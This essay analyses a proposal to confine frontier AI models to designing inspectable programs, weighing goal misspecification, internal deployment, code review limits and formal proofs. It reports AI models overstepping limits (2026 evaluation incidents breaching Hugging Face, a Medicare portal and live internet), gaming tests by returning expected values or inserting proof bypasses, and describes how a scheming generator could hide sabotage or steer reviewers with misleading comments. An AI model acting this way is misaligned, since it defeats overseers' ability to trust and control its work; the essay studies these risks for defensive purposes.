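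Frequent revision can restore much of the agency that a design-only rule removes. If a company sends its program's logs to the generator every night and installs a new version every morning, the generator responds to the effects of its work a day later. If the revisions were hourly and no one read the changes, the generator would be close to an agent running the system. A design-only rule therefore has to limit how often the generator revises a program and which run-time data it receives, and companies that need to fix faults quickly will press for looser limits.

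### What remains in the workshop

Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make an AI agent less dangerous. Developers can narrow its knowledge to one field, reduce the scope of its actions, or limit how far ahead it can plan. Restricting a model to design work partly limits its actions. It doesn't narrow the model's knowledge, since a model that writes software for ports and hospitals has to know a good deal about both. How far ahead the model can plan depends on how long the design jobs are.

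The design environment also gives the model ways to act, the most important of which is running code. AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, for instance, run before anyone reads them. Engineers may examine the winning program closely and never look at the rest. If the test environment has outside connections, the model can reach the outside world through code that no one has reviewed.

Developers have good reasons to connect a design model to outside resources. A model that writes software for a port would probably do better with access to the port's records, online manuals and a live system to query. But each connection would also give the model another way to affect things beyond its design work.

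The generator can also influence people through the comments, explanations and suggested tests it may produce alongside the code, all of which affect where reviewers look. A reassuring comment above a dangerous function might lead a tired reviewer to skip that function. Developers can strip out the comments, though this makes the program harder to follow, and have someone else write the tests. Defects that the generator hides in the code itself need other remedies.

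Restricting a model to design work doesn't change its weights, so the model keeps any goals it learned in training. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce unwanted goals. In goal misspecification, developers specify a goal that can be interpreted in ways they did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that produces the right behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. Both happen before anyone decides how to use the finished model. A model with an unwanted goal would have fewer ways to pursue it when restricted to design work than when deployed as an agent, but it would still have a reason to use them.

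### Whether a capable designer must have goals

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same property. He defines wanting purely by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Long real-world projects are full of surprises, and a system that changed its goal after each surprise would never finish. Soares therefore expects AI systems that become good at such projects to show this kind of wanting.

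He also claims, though he admits he argues for this less, that the target a system ends up pursuing may not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting things like good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. A system that is very good at overcoming obstacles but pursues the wrong target might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

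*Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the book's online supplement, adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks demand more initiative. In one of its examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. The model is old and the tasks were short, but the example shows that training can give a model the wrong target even in ordinary design work.

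Drexler and Skalse, by contrast, regard design work as a bounded task that needs no lasting goals. Segerie and Gédéon similarly compare their coding model to a translator. They point out that composing good music once seemed to require full agency, but music generators now do it without. They still call their coding model "kind of dangerous" and would keep it below the level of the best human programmers.

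Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency, but argue that generating scientific hypotheses and designing good experiments do not require human-like agency. Their Scientist AI would use its probability estimates to choose experiments, with no need for reinforcement learning. If they are right, a model's goals come more from how it is trained than from how difficult its work is. That is encouraging for future generators, but gives little assurance about a frontier model that developers have already trained with reinforcement learning to finish hard tasks.

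Much of the disagreement depends on who or what directs a long project. In AlphaEvolve, an ordinary program runs the loop, so the language models never have to follow a plan over several weeks. By Soares's definition, the combined system wants a high score, since it keeps moving toward one despite many failures. But people wrote the scoring code and can read it, and they can stop the loop. Where no one can write a scorer, as with software for a government ministry, people have to direct the project themselves or let the model do it. Soares's argument is much stronger if the model does it.

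Soares also grants that wanting comes in degrees, and that even a chess program has some, because it steers toward checkmate however its opponent plays. People don't worry about this because the program acts only on the chessboard. A generator might be just as persistent within a codebase without trying to affect anything outside it. It becomes dangerous if it applies the same persistence to the network, the test system or the reviewers.

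Experiments could help separate these views. Researchers could give one agent a long design job, then divide the same job into short tasks for fresh copies of the model, with people or a simple script directing them. If both approaches worked equally well on hard projects, that would suggest that design does not need one model pursuing a target for months. Researchers could also block the permitted way of finishing a job, leave a forbidden way open, and count how often the model takes it instead of reporting the problem.

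Researchers would learn the most by training the model not to do jobs the forbidden way. On Soares's view, this should get harder as the jobs get longer, or make the model worse at finishing them. If Drexler and Skalse are right, the training should be fairly easy and barely affect how well the model finishes jobs. Researchers would also need to call off some jobs halfway and check that the model stops.

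### The incidents of 2026, by stage

Several security incidents in 2026 provide some evidence, although they were not experiments. In the most serious, in July, OpenAI's models breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) described the breach as a security incident "during model evaluation". According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally.

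The breach led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In the worst case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. All six runs were cybersecurity evaluations, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for public release.

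In the Medicare incident of 19 June (Australian time), an unreleased OpenAI model that had been researching medical spending obtained non-public statistics from a portal of Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry this happened during an evaluation and that the model accessed no personal health records. The claim that it happened during an evaluation rests on OpenAI's own account, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is consistent with it. That report describes an internal agent without the usual public safeguards and says OpenAI found the incident while reviewing evaluation and training runs.

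During a training run on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work with its most capable models. The pause also followed the disclosure that OpenAI agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

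None of these incidents occurred in public deployment, so a rule that only kept frontier models out of public service would not have prevented any of them.

A stricter rule might allow a model only to write artifacts. It would have ruled out these runs, because the models were searching for information or attempting security challenges. But developers would still have to train a model on hard problems before it could write good software, and find out how dangerous it is. Cybersecurity evaluations are one way to learn whether a model could escape the environment it works in, so banning them would leave developers knowing less about the model they rely on.

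Better isolation would have done more. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did. OpenAI's safety case for the September run also assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet. Evaluators sometimes provide access on purpose. OpenAI describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute left the internet connected so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. A design-only programme would depend on the same kind of isolation, and on someone noticing quickly when it failed. OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare incident, and Anthropic's staff did not find its earliest incident, from April, until late July.

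These incidents do not show that public deployment is safer than evaluation. The developers found many of them by searching their own training and evaluation records, which would not include incidents caused by customers' agents. OpenAI searched roughly 50 petabytes of material, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. If so, a model can be more dangerous during evaluation than after public release, because evaluators remove safeguards to measure what it can do.

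The limited scope of the tasks is the most important detail for the dispute about goals. In September the agent was looking for information about one person, and in June the model was researching medical spending. Both requests were finite, yet the models used means that weren't permitted. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI concluded models had broken into Hugging Face by "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This supports Soares's first claim and weakens the assumption that a model given a bounded task will use only permitted means.

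His second claim has much less support. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own" in its incidents, since the models kept working on the assigned challenge. When there were signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, but a newer research model stopped. If developers can reliably train models to stop like this, Drexler and Skalse have the stronger argument. However, Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents, and it was judging its own products. The September agent is less encouraging, because OpenAI's reward signal correctly penalised the behaviour and the agent did it anyway. Further training might have removed the habit, but OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

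### Use inside the developer

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, uses the term internal deployment for making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used within the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. A company can use such a model to speed up its own research, and may see a competitive advantage in not releasing it. Under a design-only rule, every use of a frontier model would be internal.

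No one outside the companies can say what share of a model's total use this would be. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant lack of information about internal deployment. One of the few figures they give is that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. The absolute amount is large, since Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. That count excludes staff using models for everyday work, which a loosely written rule would also allow.

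Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's sample were bad, or about one in 23,500. The sample consisted of cybersecurity evaluations in which a model could have reached the internet, so the rate for ordinary training should be far lower. But even a rate a thousand times lower would produce about 40 bad runs in every billion.

Some of the riskiest internal work is also design work. Developers improve AI largely by writing programs and running experiments, so a model that does AI research could comply with a design-only rule. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions two OpenAI researchers who boasted in July 2025 of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. A short, readable training script can produce a neural network that no one can read. Unless the rule also restricts what the model may design, the transparent artifacts it permits could include a program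 that trains the next opaque model.

Stix and colleagues worry about this situation when the model is scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model helping to automate AI research could gain access to more and more computing power and influence later systems. It might also take over the work of the safety researchers meant to catch it. Their other main concern is that people running a company with a rapidly improving internal model could gather enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders noticed. A design-only rule does not prevent this, and it might make outside scrutiny harder if customers and independent researchers saw only the artifacts.

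For these reasons, the proposal needs rules for the model's internal use as well as for deployment. Stix and colleagues recommend testing models for scheming before internal use and limiting who may use them and for what. They also recommend dedicated oversight bodies, reports to selected government agencies, and emergency plans made with governments. Some legal groundwork may already exist. They found that in most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed laws they examined, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A design-only rule should state explicitly whether internal use counts as deployment, because a company could otherwise claim to have deployed nothing while thousands of copies of its model worked on internal projects.

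Even a well-written rule restricting a model to design work limits only what its rightful owner does with it. The danger from a stolen copy depends on what the model can do, and anyone who copied the weights and had enough computing power could run it as an agent, with no reviewers and no limits on its use. Keeping the model out of public service might reduce the risk of theft a little, because fewer data centres would need a copy. But the generator has to be extremely capable to be useful, which also makes its weights worth stealing.

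### When the artifact is itself an agent

Restricting the model to design work does not prevent the readable program it designs from being an agent in Karnofsky's sense, one that calculates the best action and then executes it. Such a program has an explicit goal in its scoring function. If it had a good model of the world and wide access to other systems, it would have all three parts of agency. Reviewers could read its goal, which they cannot do with a neural network, but the program would still pursue that goal in situations they had not considered.

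Segerie and Gédéon call fully autonomous AGI too dangerous even if it is transparent, because they expect that a powerful autonomous agent loose in the world might replace people. They prefer many limited systems that work together, such as a household robot with one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. They think a robot controlled by a general model might kill its owner if a neighbour bypassed its safeguards, whereas the dishwashing function in their robot could only put plates in the dishwasher.

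Segerie and Gédéon's plan for building such agents borrows from Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft. In Voyager, a language model writes new functions as it plays, and each one gives the player another skill. They would instead have reviewers approve the whole program before release and delete dangerous skills, such as fighting people. After release, the program would neither learn nor call the language model, so it could not gain skills that reviewers had not seen. Approved skills can still be dangerous in combination. For example, a robot that can open doors and carry hot pans can do harm that neither skill would do alone.

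Segerie and Gédéon also consider a much more ambitious artifact, a plain-code replacement for a future general model such as a GPT-7. They rate this path as feasible but unsafe. If it succeeded, the generator could remain restricted to design work while a program of similar ability was deployed.

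## What inspection of an artifact can establish

Suppose the generator is honest but fallible, so that any faults in its programs are accidents. Developers could test such a program on many inputs, as they would test a neural network, without reading it. But reading can rule out a kind of failure for every possible input, which testing usually can't. Whether it does in practice depends on how the program is built and how well people read it.

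### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency is about the procedure that produced the model. Training a linear model, for example, provably reaches a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

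*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's scheme but uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe a model whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny. The proposed artifacts lack algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because an opaque network writes the programs.

Simulatability can establish surprisingly little, even though it sounds like the strictest requirement. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be enormous even though any one path through it is short. A nurse could follow one patient down such a tree in a minute and learn nothing about the thousands of other branches. Working through a single case by hand tests the tree only on that case, and takes longer than running it.

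The safety argument needs a stronger form of decomposability, in which reviewers understand the parts and how they combine well enough to draw conclusions about all inputs. Explaining each part separately can mislead them. In one of Lipton's examples, a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton also argues that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

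### A claim about every patient

A small example shows what this kind of understanding provides. Suppose a generator writes a rule list for an emergency department, using ten yes/no facts about each patient. The program applies the first rule that fits, and the list begins:

1. If the patient is under 40 and has no fever, send the patient home.
2. If the patient has a stiff neck, admit the patient.

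The hospital wants to be certain the program never sends home a patient with a stiff neck. Ten yes/no inputs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 512 of them include a stiff neck. A computer can run the program on all 512 in less than a second. It would find 128 in which the program sends the patient home, because rule 1 sends home everyone under 40 without a fever before rule 2 can apply. Each rule might look reasonable to a doctor, but they are in the wrong order. If the programmers swap them, there are no failures.

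The hospital could run this check without understanding the rules, and it could test a neural network on the same 1,024 combinations. But reading the program also shows that it uses only those ten facts, and that no clock or memory of earlier patients could change its answers later.

Reading also works when there are too many input combinations to test. Sixty yes/no inputs allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take a computer checking a million a second more than 36,000 years. But if the stiff-neck rule is at the top of the list, a reader can see at once that no later rule will ever apply to the patients it covers. Formal proof can establish such facts about some larger programs.

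The medical advice program that Skalse imagined in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* may be even easier to check for homeopathy. If the program can only return treatments from a fixed list, and no homeopathic remedy is on the list, no combination of symptoms can produce one. This check works only if the reviewer recognises the remedies by name and the program doesn't fetch text from anywhere else. It would show that the program never recommends homeopathy, but not that its advice is good.

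One reader of Skalse's post objected that hard tasks are full of edge cases, on which ad hoc rules would fail. He wrote that transparency would help people understand the failures afterwards, but the rules would be no more robust than a trained model. In the triage example, two rules were enough to cause a failure, and a program with 2,000 rules has about two million pairs that might interact. This is a serious objection to relying on such a program for good advice in general, but it has less force against a narrow prohibition, because programmers can enforce the prohibition with a final check on every recommendation. For example, a last line that removes any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy works regardless of how the earlier rules interact.

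Reading a model can even expose a fault that improves its accuracy on test data. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but that was because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. A doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" would probably have questioned it immediately.

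### What a clean test record shows

With a black box, developers have to rely mostly on tests. Suppose they run *n* random tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is

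*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. That may be good enough for a film recommender, but a system that makes ten million decisions a year could fail 3,000 times annually at that rate. Developers would need about three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion.

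The bound also holds only if the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2026) gives an example of a function that behaves differently for exactly one 32-bit number. A random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being that number, so ten thousand random tests would have about a one in 430,000 chance of including it. The testers would almost certainly find no failures and get a bound of 0.03%, which is correct for random inputs.

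An honest programmer can easily create such a fault. Suppose a pressure sensor sends 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, to mean "no reading", and the control program treats it as a real pressure. Random tests would almost never include that number, but a broken sensor would send it every time. An engineer who knows the sensor could read the code and notice that it doesn't handle missing readings.

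The best testing methods use the program's structure instead of relying on random inputs. Ichikawa describes coverage-based fuzzing, in which a tool records which parts of the code each input reaches and builds new tests from the inputs that reach new parts. Other tools analyse the source code to work out which input would trigger a given branch. Such tools would find Ichikawa's special number much sooner than random testing would. A typical neural network gives them less structure to use, because it runs largely the same arithmetic whatever the input, so explicit code makes testing more powerful too.

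Reading and testing also tend to catch different mistakes. *Defect Detection Efficiency A Combined Approach* (2014) summarises an experiment by Basili and colleagues in which professional programmers found more faults by reading code than by structural testing, which aims to run every statement. They were better at finding faults in the connections between parts of a program when they read the code, but found more control-flow faults through functional testing, which checks a program against its specification.

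### Whether people notice the errors

Inspection helps only if people notice the faults, and experiments suggest that they often don't. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were essentially the same for everyone.

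The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who saw a version with only two inputs were best at guessing the formula's prices. But people who could see the formula corrected its price for the unusual apartment less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

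The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who received a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

These participants were laypeople judging one apartment at a time. A reviewer would examine the formula before anyone used it, which is closer to what the researchers did. They read the formula, saw how much weight it gave to bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit this. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on busy users to catch mistakes just because they can see the formula, but weaker evidence about experts who set out to break it.

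Smaller studies show that understanding a model and finding its faults are different skills. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), people who could program answered questions about models of diabetes risk. They were at least as accurate with a decision tree as with a much shorter rule list, so the shortest artifact is not always the easiest to follow. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an earlier study in which 11 people looked for faults in data using two tools, one of which was a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate effect for each input. Four people mentioned a problem with missing values, and three mentioned redundant inputs. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the tools helped.

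Programmers miss faults in ordinary code as well. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to find where a program failed to handle its input safely. The paper describes this kind of fault as easy to detect and fix, and 105 of the participants had at least three years of professional experience. Many who missed the fault at first found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 people still could not.

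The largest body of evidence comes from spreadsheets, whose formulas anyone can open and read. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that more than 1,000 participants in nine experiments found an average of 60% of the errors. Researchers usually plant the errors, which might make them unrealistic, but *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports similar results with mistakes that students had made naturally.

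In a harder test by Warren Anderson, 65 participants who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average found 37% of the errors. None found every error, and only 2% noticed a Y2K fault, caused by storing years as two digits.

Panko estimates that a person inspecting software alone finds 20% to 40% of the errors, while the earlier paper estimates 40% to 60%. Companies therefore use teams, which usually find 60% to 80% of the errors in a round of inspection, according to Aurigemma and Panko. This is similar to what three people would find together if each found 40% of the errors independently, which is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if only 2% of people would notice an error, three readers have about a 6% chance of catching it. Omissions are especially hard to find because a missing rule leaves nothing on the page to notice.

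Most of these experiments asked people to find whatever was wrong. The hospital had a much easier task because it knew which claim it wanted to check. Inspection is most reliable when there is a specific question to answer, which is one reason the artifact proposal needs a good specification. Inspection gives much weaker assurance about dangers nobody has identified.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

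Careful inspection is also slow. Aurigemma and Panko describe the standard method for inspecting software, in which each person spends about two hours preparing and two hours meeting to cover about 100 statements. At that rate, a team of four would spend about 1,600 working hours on one round for a program of 10,000 statements, and would probably still miss at least a fifth of the errors. A frontier model can write a program of that length in far less time than the team would need to inspect it.

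*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

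The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. If these figures have the same starting point, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving more of them without comment. Over the same period, the share reviewed automatically by AI grew from about 19% to 84%.

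He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and AI-written code did not seem to need more repairs after it was merged. These are crude measures that can miss serious defects, especially rare ones. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its review figures show a trend but don't establish its cause.

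Evidence from public software projects is mixed on how often people review AI-assisted changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author reviewed a change in AI research projects from 224 organisations. The rate was typically lower for AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the difference.

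Most of this code was not written to run a hospital or a power grid, and an organisation can hold critical artifacts to a higher standard. Managers can save reviewers time by asking for shorter programs and fewer revisions. They also have to choose performance targets carefully. The company that He and colleagues studied measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which rose whether or not anyone had read them.

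## Checking an artifact without trusting the model that wrote it

An honest generator doesn't choose where its mistakes occur, but a dishonest one could place them deliberately and make them look accidental. Here, a generator is dishonest if it hides a harmful defect that it could have avoided, regardless of its internal processes.

Trusting a generator means judging both its competence (whether it can write a correct program) and its intentions (whether it tries to). A long record of good programs is fair evidence of competence but weaker evidence of intentions, because a model that can tell small jobs from important ones might save its sabotage for an important one. A competent model with bad intentions is also more dangerous because it can hide sabotage better. The models in the 2026 security incidents broke rules to finish their assigned tasks, not to sabotage them, but developers can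 hardly assume good intentions after that.

Reviewers can avoid both judgements if they ask for evidence that would be just as convincing from a liar.

### Answers that come with cheap evidence

A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a pharmacy can make *x* batches of one medicine at a profit of 3 each, and *y* batches of another at a profit of 2. It has machine time for four batches in all, and enough of a scarce ingredient for two batches of the first medicine. It wants to

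maximise 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* ≤ 2 and *x*, *y* ≥ 0

A model proposes two batches of each. The pharmacist can easily confirm that this plan respects the limits and earns 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. What the pharmacist can't see is whether some other plan earns more. So the model also supplies one number for each limit, 2 and 1, which mathematicians call dual values. The pharmacist multiplies the first limit by 2 and the second by 1, then adds them:

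2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 1 × 2

3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10

The left side is now the profit. Every permitted plan obeys both limits, so none earns more than 10, and the model's plan is the best possible.

This check does not depend on how the model found the numbers or why it offered them. If the model had proposed one batch of the first medicine and three of the second, for a profit of 9, it could not have shown that this was the best plan, because no dual values can prove an upper limit of 9 when a plan worth 10 exists. Problems of this type are called linear programs, and every linear program that has a best answer also has dual values that prove it is the best. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even for problems with a million variables.

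Many problems have no such shortcut. Skalse's *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* compares the difference between a proof and a chess move to a distinction in complexity theory. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, but larger classes contain problems for which nobody knows a quick check, such as choosing the best move in a generalised version of chess.

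Where certificates exist, they also weaken the case for readable programs. A neural network that attached valid dual values to every plan would be as safe to rely on, for this purpose, as any formula. Readability matters more when answers come without certificates, because people then need evidence about the program that produced them.

### Programs that carry proofs

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed a way to provide this evidence, which they called proof-carrying code. They wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program safely. It works like this:

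1. The owner of the computer publishes a policy, such as "the program may read only its own data".
2. The author sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software works out, from the program itself, a logical statement that guarantees obedience if it is true.
4. A small checker goes through the proof of that statement line by line, and the computer runs the program only if every step is valid.

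Suppose the policy allows a program to read a table whose ten entries have the numbers 0 to 9. The program takes a number *i*, reports an error if *i* < 0 or *i* > 9, and otherwise reads entry *i*. The owner's software turns this into a statement about every whole number:

if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* ≤ 9, then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9

This is obviously true, and its proof takes one line. If the author had written *i* > 10 in the error test, the statement would have been

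if *i* ≥ 0 and *i* ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9

which is false when *i* is 10. No valid proof of it exists, so the computer would refuse the program whether the author had mistyped or was trying to read someone else's data. Tampering with the program on its way to the owner wouldn't help either. The altered program would fail the check unless it still obeyed the policy.

The method works because checking a proof only requires applying fixed rules of logic, even when finding it requires a frontier model. Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs, has a core program called the kernel check every finished proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to study closely and for other programmers to write their own versions.

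Proofs can be enormous, but reviewers can largely ignore the part that only a machine could follow and concentrate on the specification. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents spent 11 days writing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to some 13 million lines of code. Nobody has to read that code to rely on the result, but people do have to read the statement of the theorem, which is that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2.

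Dafny and Verus, two other verification systems, use automatic logic solvers for much of the proof. This saves the author a lot of work, but the solvers are large programs, so users have to trust more software.

Proof systems also let users bypass proofs. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that people can finish it later, and Verus lets a programmer assume a falsehood, from which anything follows. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had to screen for bypasses like these and for other ways they caught language models cheating during their experiments. An organisation that accepts proofs from an untrusted model needs the same screening, and its engineers should write the screening software without that model's help.

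### How often models can supply the proof

Bursuc and colleagues use the term "vericoding" for writing a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications to measure how well language models do this. In one task, the model must write a program that adds two numbers written as lists of 0s and 1s. The result must contain only 0s and 1s, and its value must equal the sum of the two numbers. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

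The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The mix of tasks differed between languages, so the comparison is inexact. But an author has to construct more of the proof in Lean, so it is not surprising that the models did worst there.

In an easier test, DafnyBench, a model receives a finished program and only has to add the hints that the verifier needs to complete the proof. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The best single model reached about 89%, which is the fairer comparison with 68%.

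Progress in Lean is easiest to follow on Verina, a set of 189 tasks used by several teams. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports the original result from the vericoding benchmark, in which nine models together solved about a quarter of the tasks. *WybeCoder* (2026) asked for imperative programs, which work by changing stored values step by step, and ran 16 agents on each problem. *P³* (2026) had agents plan the program and its proof together, so they could choose a program that was easier to prove correct. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic, a company that builds mathematical AI, claims a much higher score for its Aristotle system.

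| System | Conditions | Verina tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models together | Original vericoding test, 2025 | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | WybeCoder, 16 agents per problem | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | WybeCoder, 16 agents per problem | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Agent with Lean tools but no special strategy | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | P³, program and proof planned together | 72.0% |
| Aristotle | Harmonic's own claim, 2025 | 96.8% |

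The conditions vary too much to show a precise trend, but agents that can revise their work against the checker clearly do far better than models given five attempts. All of these systems predate GPT-6 Astra.

Results are lower on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems that also tests whether models can write the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a specialised prover completed 54.0% of CLEVER's correctness proofs when it started from programs that people had already checked. Frontier reasoning models completed at most 23.6%.

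A low success rate limits how many artifacts can have proofs, but it doesn't make the successful ones less safe, because the checker rejects failed attempts. The small size of the tasks is a bigger limitation. Most vericoding tasks involve writing a single function, while hospital software has thousands that have to work together.

### Which of OpenAI's manuscripts carried proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The release is rare evidence of how much of a frontier model's output comes with machine-checked proofs when its developer is in a hurry to publish.

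Most of the results came without machine-checkable proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%) had them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), written after OpenAI had begun revising the collection, puts the figure at about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, which may explain the difference. Neither figure is a share of the 722 manuscripts, since several manuscripts can cover the same result.

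OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), says that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean proofs help catch errors, but three cases are a small sample. The group without Lean proofs was also larger, so all three would fairly often have come from it even if errors had nothing to do with Lean.

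noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a smaller OpenAI release in August, in which all ten results had Lean proofs. Two months later the number of results had grown more than thirtyfold, and most of them had no Lean proof. A developer using a model to write artifacts could easily make the same choice and deploy them before their proofs were ready.

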